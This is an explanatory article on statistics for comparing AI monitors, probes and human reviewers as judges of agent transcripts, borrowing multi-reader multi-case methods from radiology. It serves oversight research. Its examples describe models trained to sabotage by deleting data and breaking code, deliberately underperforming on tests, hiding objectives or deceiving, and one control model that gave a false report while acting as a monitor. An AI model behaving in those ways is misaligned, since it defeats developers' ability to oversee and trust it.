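# Comparing AI monitors with human reviewers: how to account for variation in both readers and cases

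## Monitors, reviewers and the two sources of error

AI agents are language models that carry out long tasks using tools to edit code, run commands, search the web and send messages. They sometimes do harm by mistake, because an attacker has planted instructions in their input, or because training gave them aims that nobody intended. Developers therefore check what agents do, and AI oversight researchers study which kind of checker best distinguishes harmful behaviour from benign behaviour. In a typical experiment, researchers collect records of agents at work, some harmful and some not, ask a person or a program to judge them, and count the right and wrong judgments.

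That count is an estimate from two samples. The experimenters used some of the many records that agents produce, and some of the many people or programs that could have checked them. Different records or different checkers would have given a different number. Radiologists and statisticians faced the same problem decades ago, when they compared imaging techniques by asking a few radiologists to read images from a hundred or so patients. They developed multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis, a family of methods that account for the error from both samples. Its terms also suit AI oversight. A *case* is one item to be judged, such as an agent transcript (the log of an agent's steps), a proposed command or a whole model under audit. A *reader* is anyone or anything that judges cases.

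Oversight research uses three kinds of reader. The first is the LLM monitor, a language model prompted or fine-tuned to score how suspicious a case is. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such monitors, asked them for only a yes or no on whether misbehaviour was present, and in a second setting also required them to quote the evidence for each yes. The second is the probe, a small classifier trained on the monitored model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes between its input and its output. A probe produces a score without any written judgment.

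A human reviewer reads the transcript and decides, but these decisions are not a gold standard. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small errors with large effects in a computer-using agent's long traces, could rely on the agent too much when its overall process looked reasonable, and changed their sense of what was correct as they worked. A study's group of human reviewers is its *panel*.

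### Scores, flags and the area under the curve

A score is a number, or a position on a scale, for how suspicious a case looks. A flag is a yes-or-no decision, for instance to block the action or to wake an engineer. The simplest rule for turning scores into flags is a threshold, such as flagging every case that scores 50 or more. Other rules are more elaborate. The LLM auditor in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) labels single actions as benign, suspicious or malicious, and a whole trace counts as detected after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones. Requiring only two suspicious verdicts would make the same auditor flag traces more readily.

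Studies judge a flag against the *reference label*, the label (harmful or benign) that they treat as the truth about a case. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful cases that a reader flags; medical writers call it sensitivity, and machine-learning papers call it the true positive rate. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of benign cases that a reader flags, which equals one minus specificity in medical writing. A reader who flags everything has a catch rate of 100%, so neither rate means much alone. Lowering the threshold raises each rate or leaves it unchanged. The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal detection) plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds.

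The area under that curve, the *AUC*, measures how well the scores separate the two groups. In radiology, it is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, as Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. To compute the AUC here, we pair every harmful case with every benign case. A pair earns 1 if the harmful case has the higher score, ½ if the two tie, and 0 otherwise. The AUC is the average over all pairs.

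Suppose a reader gives three harmful transcripts the scores 90, 60 and 40, and three benign ones 60, 30 and 10. There are nine pairs of one harmful and one benign transcript.

- The harmful transcript at 90 beats all three benign ones and earns 3.
- The one at 60 ties with the benign 60 and beats the other two, which makes 2½.
- The one at 40 loses to the benign 60 and beats the other two, which makes 2.

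The total is 7½ out of 9, an AUC of 0.83. Uninformative scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. At a threshold of 50, the same reader has a catch rate of two thirds and a false-alarm rate of one third. At a threshold of 40, it catches all three harmful transcripts with no more false alarms. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten points to every score could change which transcripts are flagged but would leave the AUC at 0.83.

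Hanley and McNeil analyzed one radiologist's ratings of 109 CT images, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Pairing each normal image with each abnormal one gives 2,958 pairs, which scored 2,642 points in total, for an AUC of 0.893 with an estimated standard error of 0.032. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. This one covers only variation due to the choice of images. It describes how far the AUC would move if the same radiologist rated images from another 109 patients. It doesn't measure how the AUC would change with a second radiologist, and no formula could have estimated that from data on only one.

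### A grid of readers and cases

Now let four reviewers score the same six transcripts. Reviewer A gives the scores from the example above; the other rows are equally invented.

| Reader | Harmful 1 | Harmful 2 | Harmful 3 | Benign 1 | Benign 2 | Benign 3 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.83 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0.78 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 1.00 |
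| D | 70 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 0.56 |

The panel's average AUC is 0.79. If the experimenters had recruited only reviewers A and C, they would have reported 0.92, and with only B and D they would have reported 0.67. The choice of transcripts matters just as much. Without the third harmful transcript, which most reviewers found hard, the panel's average rises to 0.90. Without the first, which was easy, it falls to 0.69. A monitor with an AUC of 0.80 would look better or worse than "human reviewers" depending on which reviewers and transcripts happened to be in the grid.

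A large sample of reviewers does not make up for a small sample of transcripts, or the reverse. Suppose the experimenters hire four hundred reviewers and keep the six transcripts. The average AUC will be a precise estimate of how well such reviewers do on *these six transcripts*. Every reviewer reads the same awkward third transcript, which shifts nearly all their AUCs in the same direction. An error bar computed from the spread among reviewers would therefore be very narrow and would leave out the larger part of the uncertainty. Similarly, scoring a hundred thousand independently drawn transcripts with one monitor gives its AUC to within a fraction of a percentage point, but gives no information about a different model, or about the same model with a different prompt. Asking one reader to judge the same cases again helps least, because it averages out only that reader's own inconsistency.

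Real readers do differ this much. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. They caught between 63% and 97% of the cancers and raised false alarms on between 15% and 66% of the cancer-free images. Some of the variation in catch rates is luck, because only 30 of the women had cancer and a single miss lowers a radiologist's rate by more than three points. But luck could hardly explain a fifty-point gap in false-alarm rates when all the radiologists read the same 170 cancer-free images. Practice explains a little of that gap. The 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms raised false alarms on 34% of the cancer-free images, compared with 44% for the seven who did not, though catch rates covered the same range in both groups.

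Language models also vary as readers. *GIM* (2026) provides evidence from models that grade other models' answers on a benchmark, a job close to monitoring. The most lenient and the strictest of these judges were 1.10 logits apart (a logit is a unit of log-odds), about a third of the range of ability among the models under test, and replacing one judge with another could change the ranking. *GIM* corrects for this by estimating each judge's leniency and subtracting it. The correction works only for the five judges included in the calculation, a limit that comes from using a sample of readers.

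Oversight researchers already collect such grids. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, examined whether language models could stand in for expert review. Three models filled in the human reviewers' full questionnaire on the same 60 sealed packets, without access to the agent's name or score. Any conclusion about language models in general, on agents' work in general, would have to account for the grid having three rows, one per model, and 60 columns, one per packet.

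### The fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark published *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, which gave psychologists a name for the mistake of accounting for one sample and forgetting the other. A factor in an experiment is *random* if its levels stand for a larger population, and *fixed* if the conclusion concerns only the levels studied. Clark criticized his colleagues for treating their participants as random but their words as fixed, and then drawing conclusions about language in general.

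The mistake is easy to make because the standard procedure hides it. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes a memory researcher testing whether people recall words better under one condition than another. The researcher computes each participant's mean over the word list and then runs a test on those means. Averaging removes the individual words from the data. If a few words favour one condition, every participant's mean shifts in the same direction, and the agreement among participants looks like evidence for the effect. Wolsiefer, writing about measures of implicit attitudes, notes that the result of such a test generalises to new participants only if they see the same stimuli.

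How much damage this does depends on how much the items vary. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments and recorded how often each of four tests gave a false positive. In extreme cases, the two tests that account for variation in only one of the samples could exceed their intended error rate at least tenfold, turning a nominal 5% into 50% or more. Tests that account for variation in both samples were very conservative when the items, or the participants' responses to the treatment, hardly varied, which made them more likely to miss real effects.

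Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, credit Clark's paper with a profound effect on two decades of analyses of language and memory, but the habit survived in other fields. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, observed that researchers would show participants photographs of a few Black and White faces and draw conclusions about reactions to the two groups, seldom allowing for the choice of faces. They partly blamed the older technique, analysis of variance, which makes heavy demands when participants and stimuli are both random factors. They proposed using mixed models instead, which are regression models that estimate variation among participants and among stimuli together.

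According to their 2017 review, adding participants to a study with a fixed number of stimuli increases its power (its chance of detecting a real effect) only up to a limit, which is often well below 100%. The review cites a meta-analysis in one area of research where the average study had 80 participants and only 12 targets for them to judge. An experiment with human reviewers and agent transcripts could plausibly have similar numbers, since long transcripts take a lot of effort to prepare and label. Experiments on automated monitors tend to have the opposite problem, with thousands of cases but only one model and one prompt. This is a fallacy when the conclusion is about "LLM monitors" in general, but not when the developer plans to deploy that exact monitor.

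### How radiologists came to count both

An X-ray machine produces an image and a radiologist makes the diagnosis, so nobody can measure a new machine's diagnostic value without having people read its images. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) therefore treats the clinician as part of the technology being assessed. Hanley and McNeil had provided a standard error that accounted for the random sampling of patients. When investigators began averaging over several radiologists, they needed to account for variation among the radiologists too. They could not treat the additional readings as independent, because all the radiologists had looked at the same patients.

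Gallas's list of methods begins with a regression approach by Tosteson and Begg in 1988. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz followed in 1992 with a method that aimed to generalize to the populations of both readers and cases, and Obuchowski and Rockette introduced the method on which most later work builds in 1995. More have appeared since. *Multireader, Multicase Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* reanalyzed three published datasets with five methods, and most led to about the same inferences despite their technical differences. The choice of method mattered less than how the analyst estimated the AUC and whether the analyst treated the readers as fixed or random.

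In an MRMC study, several readers judge many cases, usually under two or more conditions, and the analysis treats both the readers and the cases as samples. A *condition* is one of the ways of reading being compared, which radiologists call a "test" or "modality". According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, these studies usually have four to ten radiologists, 25 to 100 diseased cases and a similar number of healthy ones. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) uses a typical example, in which five radiologists each rated 114 patients from two kinds of magnetic resonance image. Of these patients, 45 had a tear in the wall of the aorta. The average AUC was 0.941 with one kind of image and 0.897 with the other. With both radiologists and patients treated as samples, the 95% confidence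 interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.088, so even with 1,140 readings the difference was not quite significant at the conventional 5% level.

*Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (2014) describes the design as a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirement for evaluating products before they reach the market. The FDA now sees the design mostly in studies of AI aids. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023) describes the typical study, in which clinicians read a set of images with and without the software's output. The analysis tests whether they do better with it, and whether that result generalizes to clinicians and patients outside the study. The same design can test whether an LLM monitor helps human reviewers, with agent transcripts in place of the images and the monitor in place of the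 software.

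## What counts as a case, and how its true label is known

In radiology, a case is usually a patient, and doctors can often learn who was ill from surgery, a biopsy or a few years of follow-up. Researchers studying AI oversight, by contrast, can divide an agent's work into cases of several sizes, and often nobody can establish afterwards whether the agent intended harm or even caused any.

### Choosing the unit

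The smallest useful case is a single action, such as one command. A case can also be a transcript, which covers one run of the agent, or a session, which may cover several requests from the same user. The largest case is a whole model, which an auditor judges before release. The best choice is normally the unit that somebody will act on, such as a command if the monitor blocks commands, or a model if the decision is whether to release it.

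The number of independent cases is the number of units the researchers sampled, however many steps or ratings each contains. Steps in one transcript share an agent, an assignment and, if the agent is sabotaging its work, a plan. A monitor that misinterprets the plan will misjudge many of those steps. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the average number of measurements per unit and ρ is the correlation between measurements from the same unit. If a study has 100 transcripts of 50 steps each and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, so the 5,000 steps carry about as much information as 460 independent ones.

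Losses of this size occur in real data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analyzed a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages, instead of treating the questions as independent, raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Repeated measurements raise the same problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, which reduces 195 rows to 75 units in one of its measurements.

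Whole models are the scarcest cases. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An LLM agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, giving 896 audits per set but still only 56 models. With ordinary chat access, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its audits. The standard error would be 1.6 percentage points if all 896 audits were independent, and 6.4 points if the 16 audits of a model always had the same result. The true standard error is probably well above 1.6 points, because success depended heavily on the model. The agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Even the 56 models are not fully independent, since they share 14 behaviours and one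 base model. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* has a similar limit, because all its sabotaged variants come from nine codebases.

### An audit of five models

The AI company Anthropic audits its Claude models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an audit would catch a model that was sabotaging the company. They trained three models to commit sabotage, such as deleting data and breaking code, but not to hide it. Two benign models served as controls. An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, then wrote reports and computed scores. Sam Bowman, a co-author who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, worked from this material without knowing which model was which. He classified all five correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage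 above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

That is a catch rate of three out of three and a false-alarm rate of zero out of two. The usual standard error for a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero for both, which would mean that five models were enough to know both rates exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against using this formula for small samples and describes better methods, including the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval. If the true catch rate is p, the auditor catches three out of three with probability p³. The lower limit of the 95% interval is the p that solves p³ = 0.025, which is 29%. For the false-alarm rate, the upper limit solves (1 − p)² = 0.025, which gives 84%.

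So the data are compatible with an audit that misses most saboteurs, and with one that accuses most benign models. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the exact one tends to be too wide, but the Wilson interval still includes detection rates as low as 44% and false-accusation rates as high as 66%. Both intervals leave out variation among auditors, since Bowman was the only one, and both treat the models as random draws from a population that nobody can list. The result is still evidence of skill, because someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right only once in 32 tries on average.

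Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs, both in its summary report and in its average scores. The exact 95% confidence interval for one out of three runs from 1% to 91%. The human and the agent differed on two saboteurs, and if they were equally good, both differences would favour the human one time in four. The count is therefore weak evidence about whether an audit needs a human, and the way the agent failed is better evidence. It judged almost all the individual transcripts correctly, including incriminating ones from the two saboteurs it missed, so it would have looked like an excellent reader if the cases had been transcripts rather than models. But its summary and averages did not reflect those incriminating transcripts. For example, if 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 9 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.07, barely higher than for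 a model with no incriminating transcripts. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

The choice of benign models also mattered. Both controls behaved worse than Anthropic's released Claude models, and one gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

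Other audits of whole models are equally small. Jordan and Joseph, in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, describe a team that tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team classified one of the five correctly, and two after it was allowed to fine-tune the models. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, four teams audited a single model, and three found its hidden objective. With four readers (the teams) and one case (the model), the study gives some idea of how auditors vary, but it doesn't show how they would do on other models or how often they would raise false alarms.

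### Making the misbehaviour

In the saboteur audit, the experimenters knew the true labels because they had made the saboteurs themselves. Researchers who train or prompt a model to misbehave know for certain what they did to it, but not everything it will do. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that their base model already had, so an auditor could find a real problem that was missing from the labels. A label also applies only to the unit that the researchers manipulated. A saboteur produces many harmless transcripts, and a benign model can produce a false report, so copying each model's label onto all its transcripts would create errors in both directions.

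Constructed cases can also be too easy. The agent in *AuditBench* succeeded in 51.3% of audits, averaged over tools, when the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two trainings against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% when the models had learned from demonstrations and had received the stronger training. The 14 behaviours were the same in both conditions, so the success rate depended heavily on how the experimenters had trained the models. Nobody knows which training method produces models most like one that became dangerous on its own.

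Cases of deception are especially hard to construct, because the label depends on what a model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote the denial as a scene from a novel, describing posture and tone of voice. A well-known honesty benchmark would label this answer dishonest, so a monitor that treated it as fiction would be marked wrong, perhaps unfairly. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so by reflex, with no aim of misleading her. Smith and colleagues conclude that the field lacks examples of strategic deception that anyone can label with confidence.

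Researchers can instead insert failures into real work. For Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), an LLM editor took genuine coding sessions and added one of five kinds of failure:

- exposed credentials
- exposed personal data
- ignored instructions
- unwanted deletions
- broader safety and security problems

A filter then removed implausible results, which left 2,904 trajectories (another word for transcripts). The material around each insertion is realistic, and the researchers know what they added. They don't know exactly how severe it is, because the editor could make an insertion more or less severe than intended. Several models that were told about the insertion therefore scored each trajectory from 1 to 10, then reviewed and corrected the scores to reach a reference label.

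The mix of cases reflects the choices of the people who injected the failures. Only 45 trajectories have the top severity, because catastrophes are hard to inject plausibly. Real sessions may also contain failures that nobody injected. The reference labels matched the researchers' own view in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. The exact confidence interval for that agreement rate starts near 95%, but the researchers had adjusted the labelling process until it did this well, so the rate is probably somewhat too high. Apollo Research also does not give the number of original sessions, so outsiders cannot tell how many independent cases the 2,904 trajectories represent.

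### Expert consensus and ambiguous cases

When researchers haven't planted the misbehaviour themselves, they can ask several experts to label each case and use the majority label. This works if the experts have more time, information or skill than the readers under test. Otherwise, any misbehaviour that a monitor catches but the experts missed counts as a false alarm, and no monitor can score better than the experts.

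Experts also disagree, and keeping only the cases on which they agree inflates the AUC of almost every reader, because readers tend to misjudge the same cases that divide experts. Take the invented grid of four reviewers and six transcripts from the previous section. Suppose experts disagreed about the third harmful transcript and the first benign one, and the experimenters dropped both.

| Reader | AUC on all six transcripts | AUC on the four clear ones |
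|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Every AUC that could rise has risen, and A, B and C now look equally good. The same arithmetic applies to large studies. If a fifth of the harmful cases and a fifth of the benign ones are ambiguous, 64% of harmful-benign pairs contain no ambiguous cases, 32% contain one and 4% contain two. A monitor might have an AUC of 0.95 on the pairs with none, 0.80 on those with one and 0.50 on those with two. Its AUC over all pairs would be 0.88, but a study that left out ambiguous cases would report 0.95, even though the monitor will have to score such cases once it is deployed.

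Some researchers settle doubtful cases with a rule. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to argue for a conviction in historical criminal trials and used an LLM judge to detect invented evidence. They instructed the judge to put any doubtful claim in a category that did not count as false. This kind of rule keeps every case in the study, but it probably labels some harmful cases benign and penalizes readers who flag them. A graded label, such as Apollo's severity score, avoids forcing a yes-or-no choice. Researchers who want yes-or-no labels can at least report the AUC with and without the doubtful cases.

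### Labels made by a model

Language models can label thousands of cases cheaply, but their labels may favour monitors that resemble them. Suppose a labelling model mislabels 10 of every 100 cases. A perfect monitor agrees with it on the other 90 and scores 90%. A monitor that makes the same ten mistakes scores 100%. A third monitor that also makes ten mistakes per hundred, but independently of the labelling model, scores about 82%. The second monitor gets the highest score, although it is less accurate than the first and no more accurate than the third.

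Models do share mistakes. When Apollo Research compared 16 LLM monitors with its reference labels, the errors of different Claude models correlated at up to 0.78, and those of two GPT models at 0.76. The Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Apollo's labels came from several models, which should reduce the advantage for monitors that share a labelling model's mistakes. But Apollo still warns that a monitor scores well by agreeing with the labelling process, whether or not that process is right.

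*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows how much the source of the labels can matter. The study tagged 200 quotations from community conversations in New York with 20 possible themes, and measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of true tags found with the share of assigned tags that are right. The model Llama scored 0.44 against the majority view of five people and 0.62 against GPT-4's tags.

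Labels can favour a type of monitor as well as a family of models. Some researchers label a case deceptive only if the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues point out that this counts all unspoken deception as benign. A monitor that searches the reasoning for such statements would look excellent, while a probe that correctly detected unspoken deception would be marked as raising false alarms.

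Labelling models might also be lenient towards agents from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges tend to give higher scores to answers from related models. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), where ten models judged material with no stylistic clues to who made it, the preference for their own work disappeared under blind evaluation. Marking a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whoever had made it. Removing the agent's name from transcripts before labelling is therefore a simple precaution, though a model may still recognise a familiar style.

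### Agreement is not accuracy

Researchers often defend a model's labels by showing that people agree with them. Wei and colleagues did this for their judge, which recorded whether each of 11 misaligned tactics, such as threats or misrepresentation, occurred in a trajectory. Doctoral students in natural language processing reviewed its verdicts on 30 trajectories. The agreement rate was 0.95, and Cohen's kappa was 0.81.

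Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so the two published figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.74. This is high because most tactics are rare, and two reviewers who almost always answer "no" will mostly agree by chance. For the six most common tactics, agreement was 0.91 and kappa 0.78. If each trajectory received one human verdict per tactic, there were 330 verdicts and 16 or 17 disagreements, about 16 of them on the six common tactics. The other five tactics added about 150 agreements, nearly all of which would be expected by chance. The verdicts also come from at most 30 independent trajectories.

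Agreement is how often two readers give the same verdict, and accuracy is how often a verdict is true. Two readers' agreement limits how high their average accuracy can be, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum. If they disagree on 30% of cases, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't exceed 85%. If they agree on everything, both may be right, or both may be missing every subtle fabrication. Only a comparison with independently known labels can show which is true. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) reports both measures for its two human annotators, who agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.90 and were separately checked for accuracy against known answers.

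The students in the persuasion study also saw the judge's verdict before giving their own. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of verdicts without much thought and would independently agree with 75% of the rest. The observed agreement would then be 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.95, although their own judgment matches the model's hardly more often than chance. Nothing suggests these students were that careless, but the agreement rate cannot rule it out.

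Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, some of whom tagged the quotations unaided while others saw a model's suggestions first. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the majority label of the unaided group and 0.79 against that of people who had seen its tags. The suggestions also made people agree more with each other, which researchers usually take as a sign of good labels. All five annotators endorsed 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked without suggestions and 38% when the interface had already highlighted them. Some suggestions may have improved the labels, since these themes have no certain answer, but the higher score still isn't independent confirmation of GPT-4's tags. Experts might be less influenced by suggestions than crowdworkers, and the models are old.

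Replacing the people with a second model does not solve the problem. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave LLM judges information about an earlier evaluation, including a wrong verdict. This prevented 48% of the corrections the judges would otherwise have made and changed 10% of their correct judgments to the wrong verdict they had seen.

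It is better to collect the human judgment first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's output only after recording their own answers, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. The second look was useful because the model found some examples that people had overlooked, and the first answers remained available as independent data. In MRMC terms, a reviewer who has seen a monitor's verdict is reading under a different condition from one who has not, so only the unaided readings can show how people compare with the monitor.

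## What counts as a reader: people, language-model monitors and probes

A study might conclude that "the monitor did better than the reviewers". That could mean one company's monitor beat five particular engineers, or that language models do this job better than engineers. The same data could lead to either claim, but the second needs a much wider error bar. Readers, whether people or programs, are a fixed factor for the first claim and a random factor for the second. To tell which applies, it helps to imagine repeating the study and ask what would change.

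| Claim about | Readers are | A repeat of the study would have |
|---|---|---|
| "These five reviewers" | Fixed | The same five people and new cases |
| "Reviewers like these" | Random | Five new people and new cases |
| "This deployed monitor" | Fixed | The same monitor and new cases |
| "Monitors of this kind" | Random | New monitors and new cases |

The four invented reviewers in the first section had AUCs between 0.56 and 1.00, with an average of 0.79. That average has no sampling error if it only describes how those four people scored those six transcripts. If we use it to estimate how well similar reviewers would do on the same transcripts, it has a standard error of 0.09, based on the spread among the four. With so few reviewers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to the maximum of 1. Extending the estimate to new transcripts would add more error.

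Hillis and Schartz allow an analysis to treat both readers and cases as random, only cases, or only readers. Treating only readers as random can suit a comparison between groups of readers, such as trainees and experienced radiologists, when a study is too small to generalize to new patients as well. For any claim about a population of readers, they recommend at least four readers, because two or three are unlikely to represent it. With fewer, they would treat the readers as fixed. By that rule, a company that tests its monitor against two of its own engineers has learned only how the monitor compares with those two. Treating readers as fixed narrows the error bar, which is legitimate only if the conclusion is limited to the readers tested. Hillis and Schartz complain that authors often don't say which population they mean.

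### When the same reader judges again

Within-reader variance is how much judgments vary when the same reader assesses the same cases more than once. It differs greatly between people, language models and probes.

People get tired, learn as they go and change their minds about borderline cases. To measure how much this affects their judgments, researchers have to give reviewers the same transcripts again, after a gap long enough for them to forget their first answers. Researchers may be tempted to skip this step because it takes reviewing time that could have gone to new transcripts.

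Getting a second reading from a language model takes only more computing. The *temperature* setting controls how randomly the model picks each successive word. Above zero, two runs on the same transcript can produce different reasoning and different scores. At zero, the model always picks the likeliest word, which removes most of the variation, although hosted models can still give slightly different outputs from run to run. A trained probe applies fixed arithmetic to the activations, so the same activations always produce the same score and its within-reader variance is zero. Its scores can still be inaccurate. For example, a broken probe that gives every case a 7 is perfectly consistent but has an AUC of 0.5.

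Repeated runs of one monitor are easy to produce, but they can't be counted as extra readers because they all share whatever makes that monitor better or worse than others. Suppose that monitors of some kind have AUCs with a standard deviation of 0.05 between monitors, and that any one monitor's AUC has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, all on the same cases. Testing ten monitors once each gives their average AUC with a standard error of 0.017. Running one monitor ten times gives a smaller standard error, 0.006, but this reflects only the variation between runs. As an estimate of the average AUC for monitors of that kind, the result is typically off by about 0.05, eight times as much. A thousand runs would reduce the calculated standard error to less than 0.001, but the estimate would still typically be off by about 0.05.

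Repeated runs do have two uses. First, they show how much of a monitor's odd scoring on a case is due to chance. If a monitor gives a harmful transcript a low score once, a single run can't show whether it always misjudges that transcript or the score was a chance result. Second, averaging repeated runs can make a monitor better. Suppose a harmful case scores 60 in half of all runs and 40 in the rest, while a benign case always scores 45. A single run ranks the pair correctly half the time, but the harmful case's average over many runs is about 50, so averaging ranks the pair correctly nearly every time. If a developer will deploy a monitor that averages five runs, the study should test the five runs together as one reader.

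### Prompts, seeds and training data

A single frozen monitor is the simplest kind of reader. If the developer will deploy exactly this model, with this prompt and these settings, the monitor is fixed and only the cases are a sample. The result stops applying when the vendor updates the model or somebody rewrites the prompt.

Ten prompts for one model are harder to classify. If the question is how well the model performs with prompts a competent engineer would write, the prompts are random and the model is fixed. The prompts should come from several engineers, because ten rewordings by one person mostly sample that person's habits. But if the developer plans to keep the best of the ten, there is only one reader, and its score on the cases used to choose it will be too high. If all ten prompts had a true AUC of 0.85, and each estimate had an independent error of about 0.02, the best would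 score 0.88 on average. Testing all the prompts on the same cases makes the errors less independent, which reduces the bias, but the chosen prompt still needs testing on new cases.

Training a probe is partly random. The *seed* is a number that determines the random steps, such as the probe's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Seeds fit the idea of a random factor better than people or language models do, because anyone can draw new ones from a well-defined population. But that population is narrow, since its seeds produce only the probes that the same procedure could produce from the same training data. Varying the seed therefore leaves out differences that new training data would cause.

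Statisticians distinguish two measures of classifier performance, both defined in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*. The first is the expected AUC of a particular trained model on new cases, which is what matters to a developer about to release that model. The second averages this AUC over all the training sets of the same size that the researchers might have drawn, so it describes the training method. Chen and Gallas (2010) explicitly compared training and testing to readers and cases in a radiology MRMC study.

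Maloof, Beiden and Wagner (2002), in *Analysis of Competing Classifiers using Components of Variance of ROC Accuracy Measures*, used this analogy to measure how much each source contributes. In each of 300 simulations, they drew ten training sets and one test set from two overlapping groups of artificial data. They trained two algorithms on every training set and tested all the classifiers on the same cases. In one setting, with 100 training examples and 25 test cases per group, the test cases contributed a variance of 0.0029 (standard deviation 0.054) to a single classifier's AUC, and the training sets contributed 0.0017 (standard deviation 0.041). The two figures overlap because both include the variance that depends on the combination of training set and test case.

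When they compared the two algorithms, the order reversed, and training data became the larger source of uncertainty about which was better, except in problems with small samples and a weak signal. Difficult test cases lowered both AUCs by similar amounts, so most of their effect cancelled out of the difference. The effect of the training sets cancelled less, because some sets suited one algorithm better than the other. Beiden, Maloof and Wagner (2003), in *A general model for finite-sample effects in training and testing*, concluded that training data is more commonly the larger source of uncertainty in such comparisons. They recommended estimating its contribution with a form of bootstrap that resamples the existing training set to make new ones and retrains the classifier on each.

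The proportions in these simulations need not hold for probes, which may have thousands of training examples. But the result raises doubt about any study that concludes one kind of probe is better than another after training both on a single dataset. The other kind might have done better with a second dataset, and changing the seed would not reveal this.

### Error bars for probes and for prompted models

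McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared probes and language models on the same task, detecting conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. This differs from detecting misbehaviour, but oversight researchers use the same kinds of readers. McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes on activations from a single layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, using about 8,000 short texts that GPT-4o had written to represent high or low stakes.

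McKenzie and colleagues compared the probes with six Llama and Gemma models that had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They used all six as prompted monitors and also fine-tuned the four smaller ones on the probes' training data. They gave each prompted monitor the conversation with two possible verdicts and turned the relative likelihood of the two into a score, rather than having the model write out an answer. This involves no random sampling, so the same conversation always gets the same score.

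All the monitors then scored six evaluation datasets that differed considerably from the training texts:

- general chatbot conversations (2,984)
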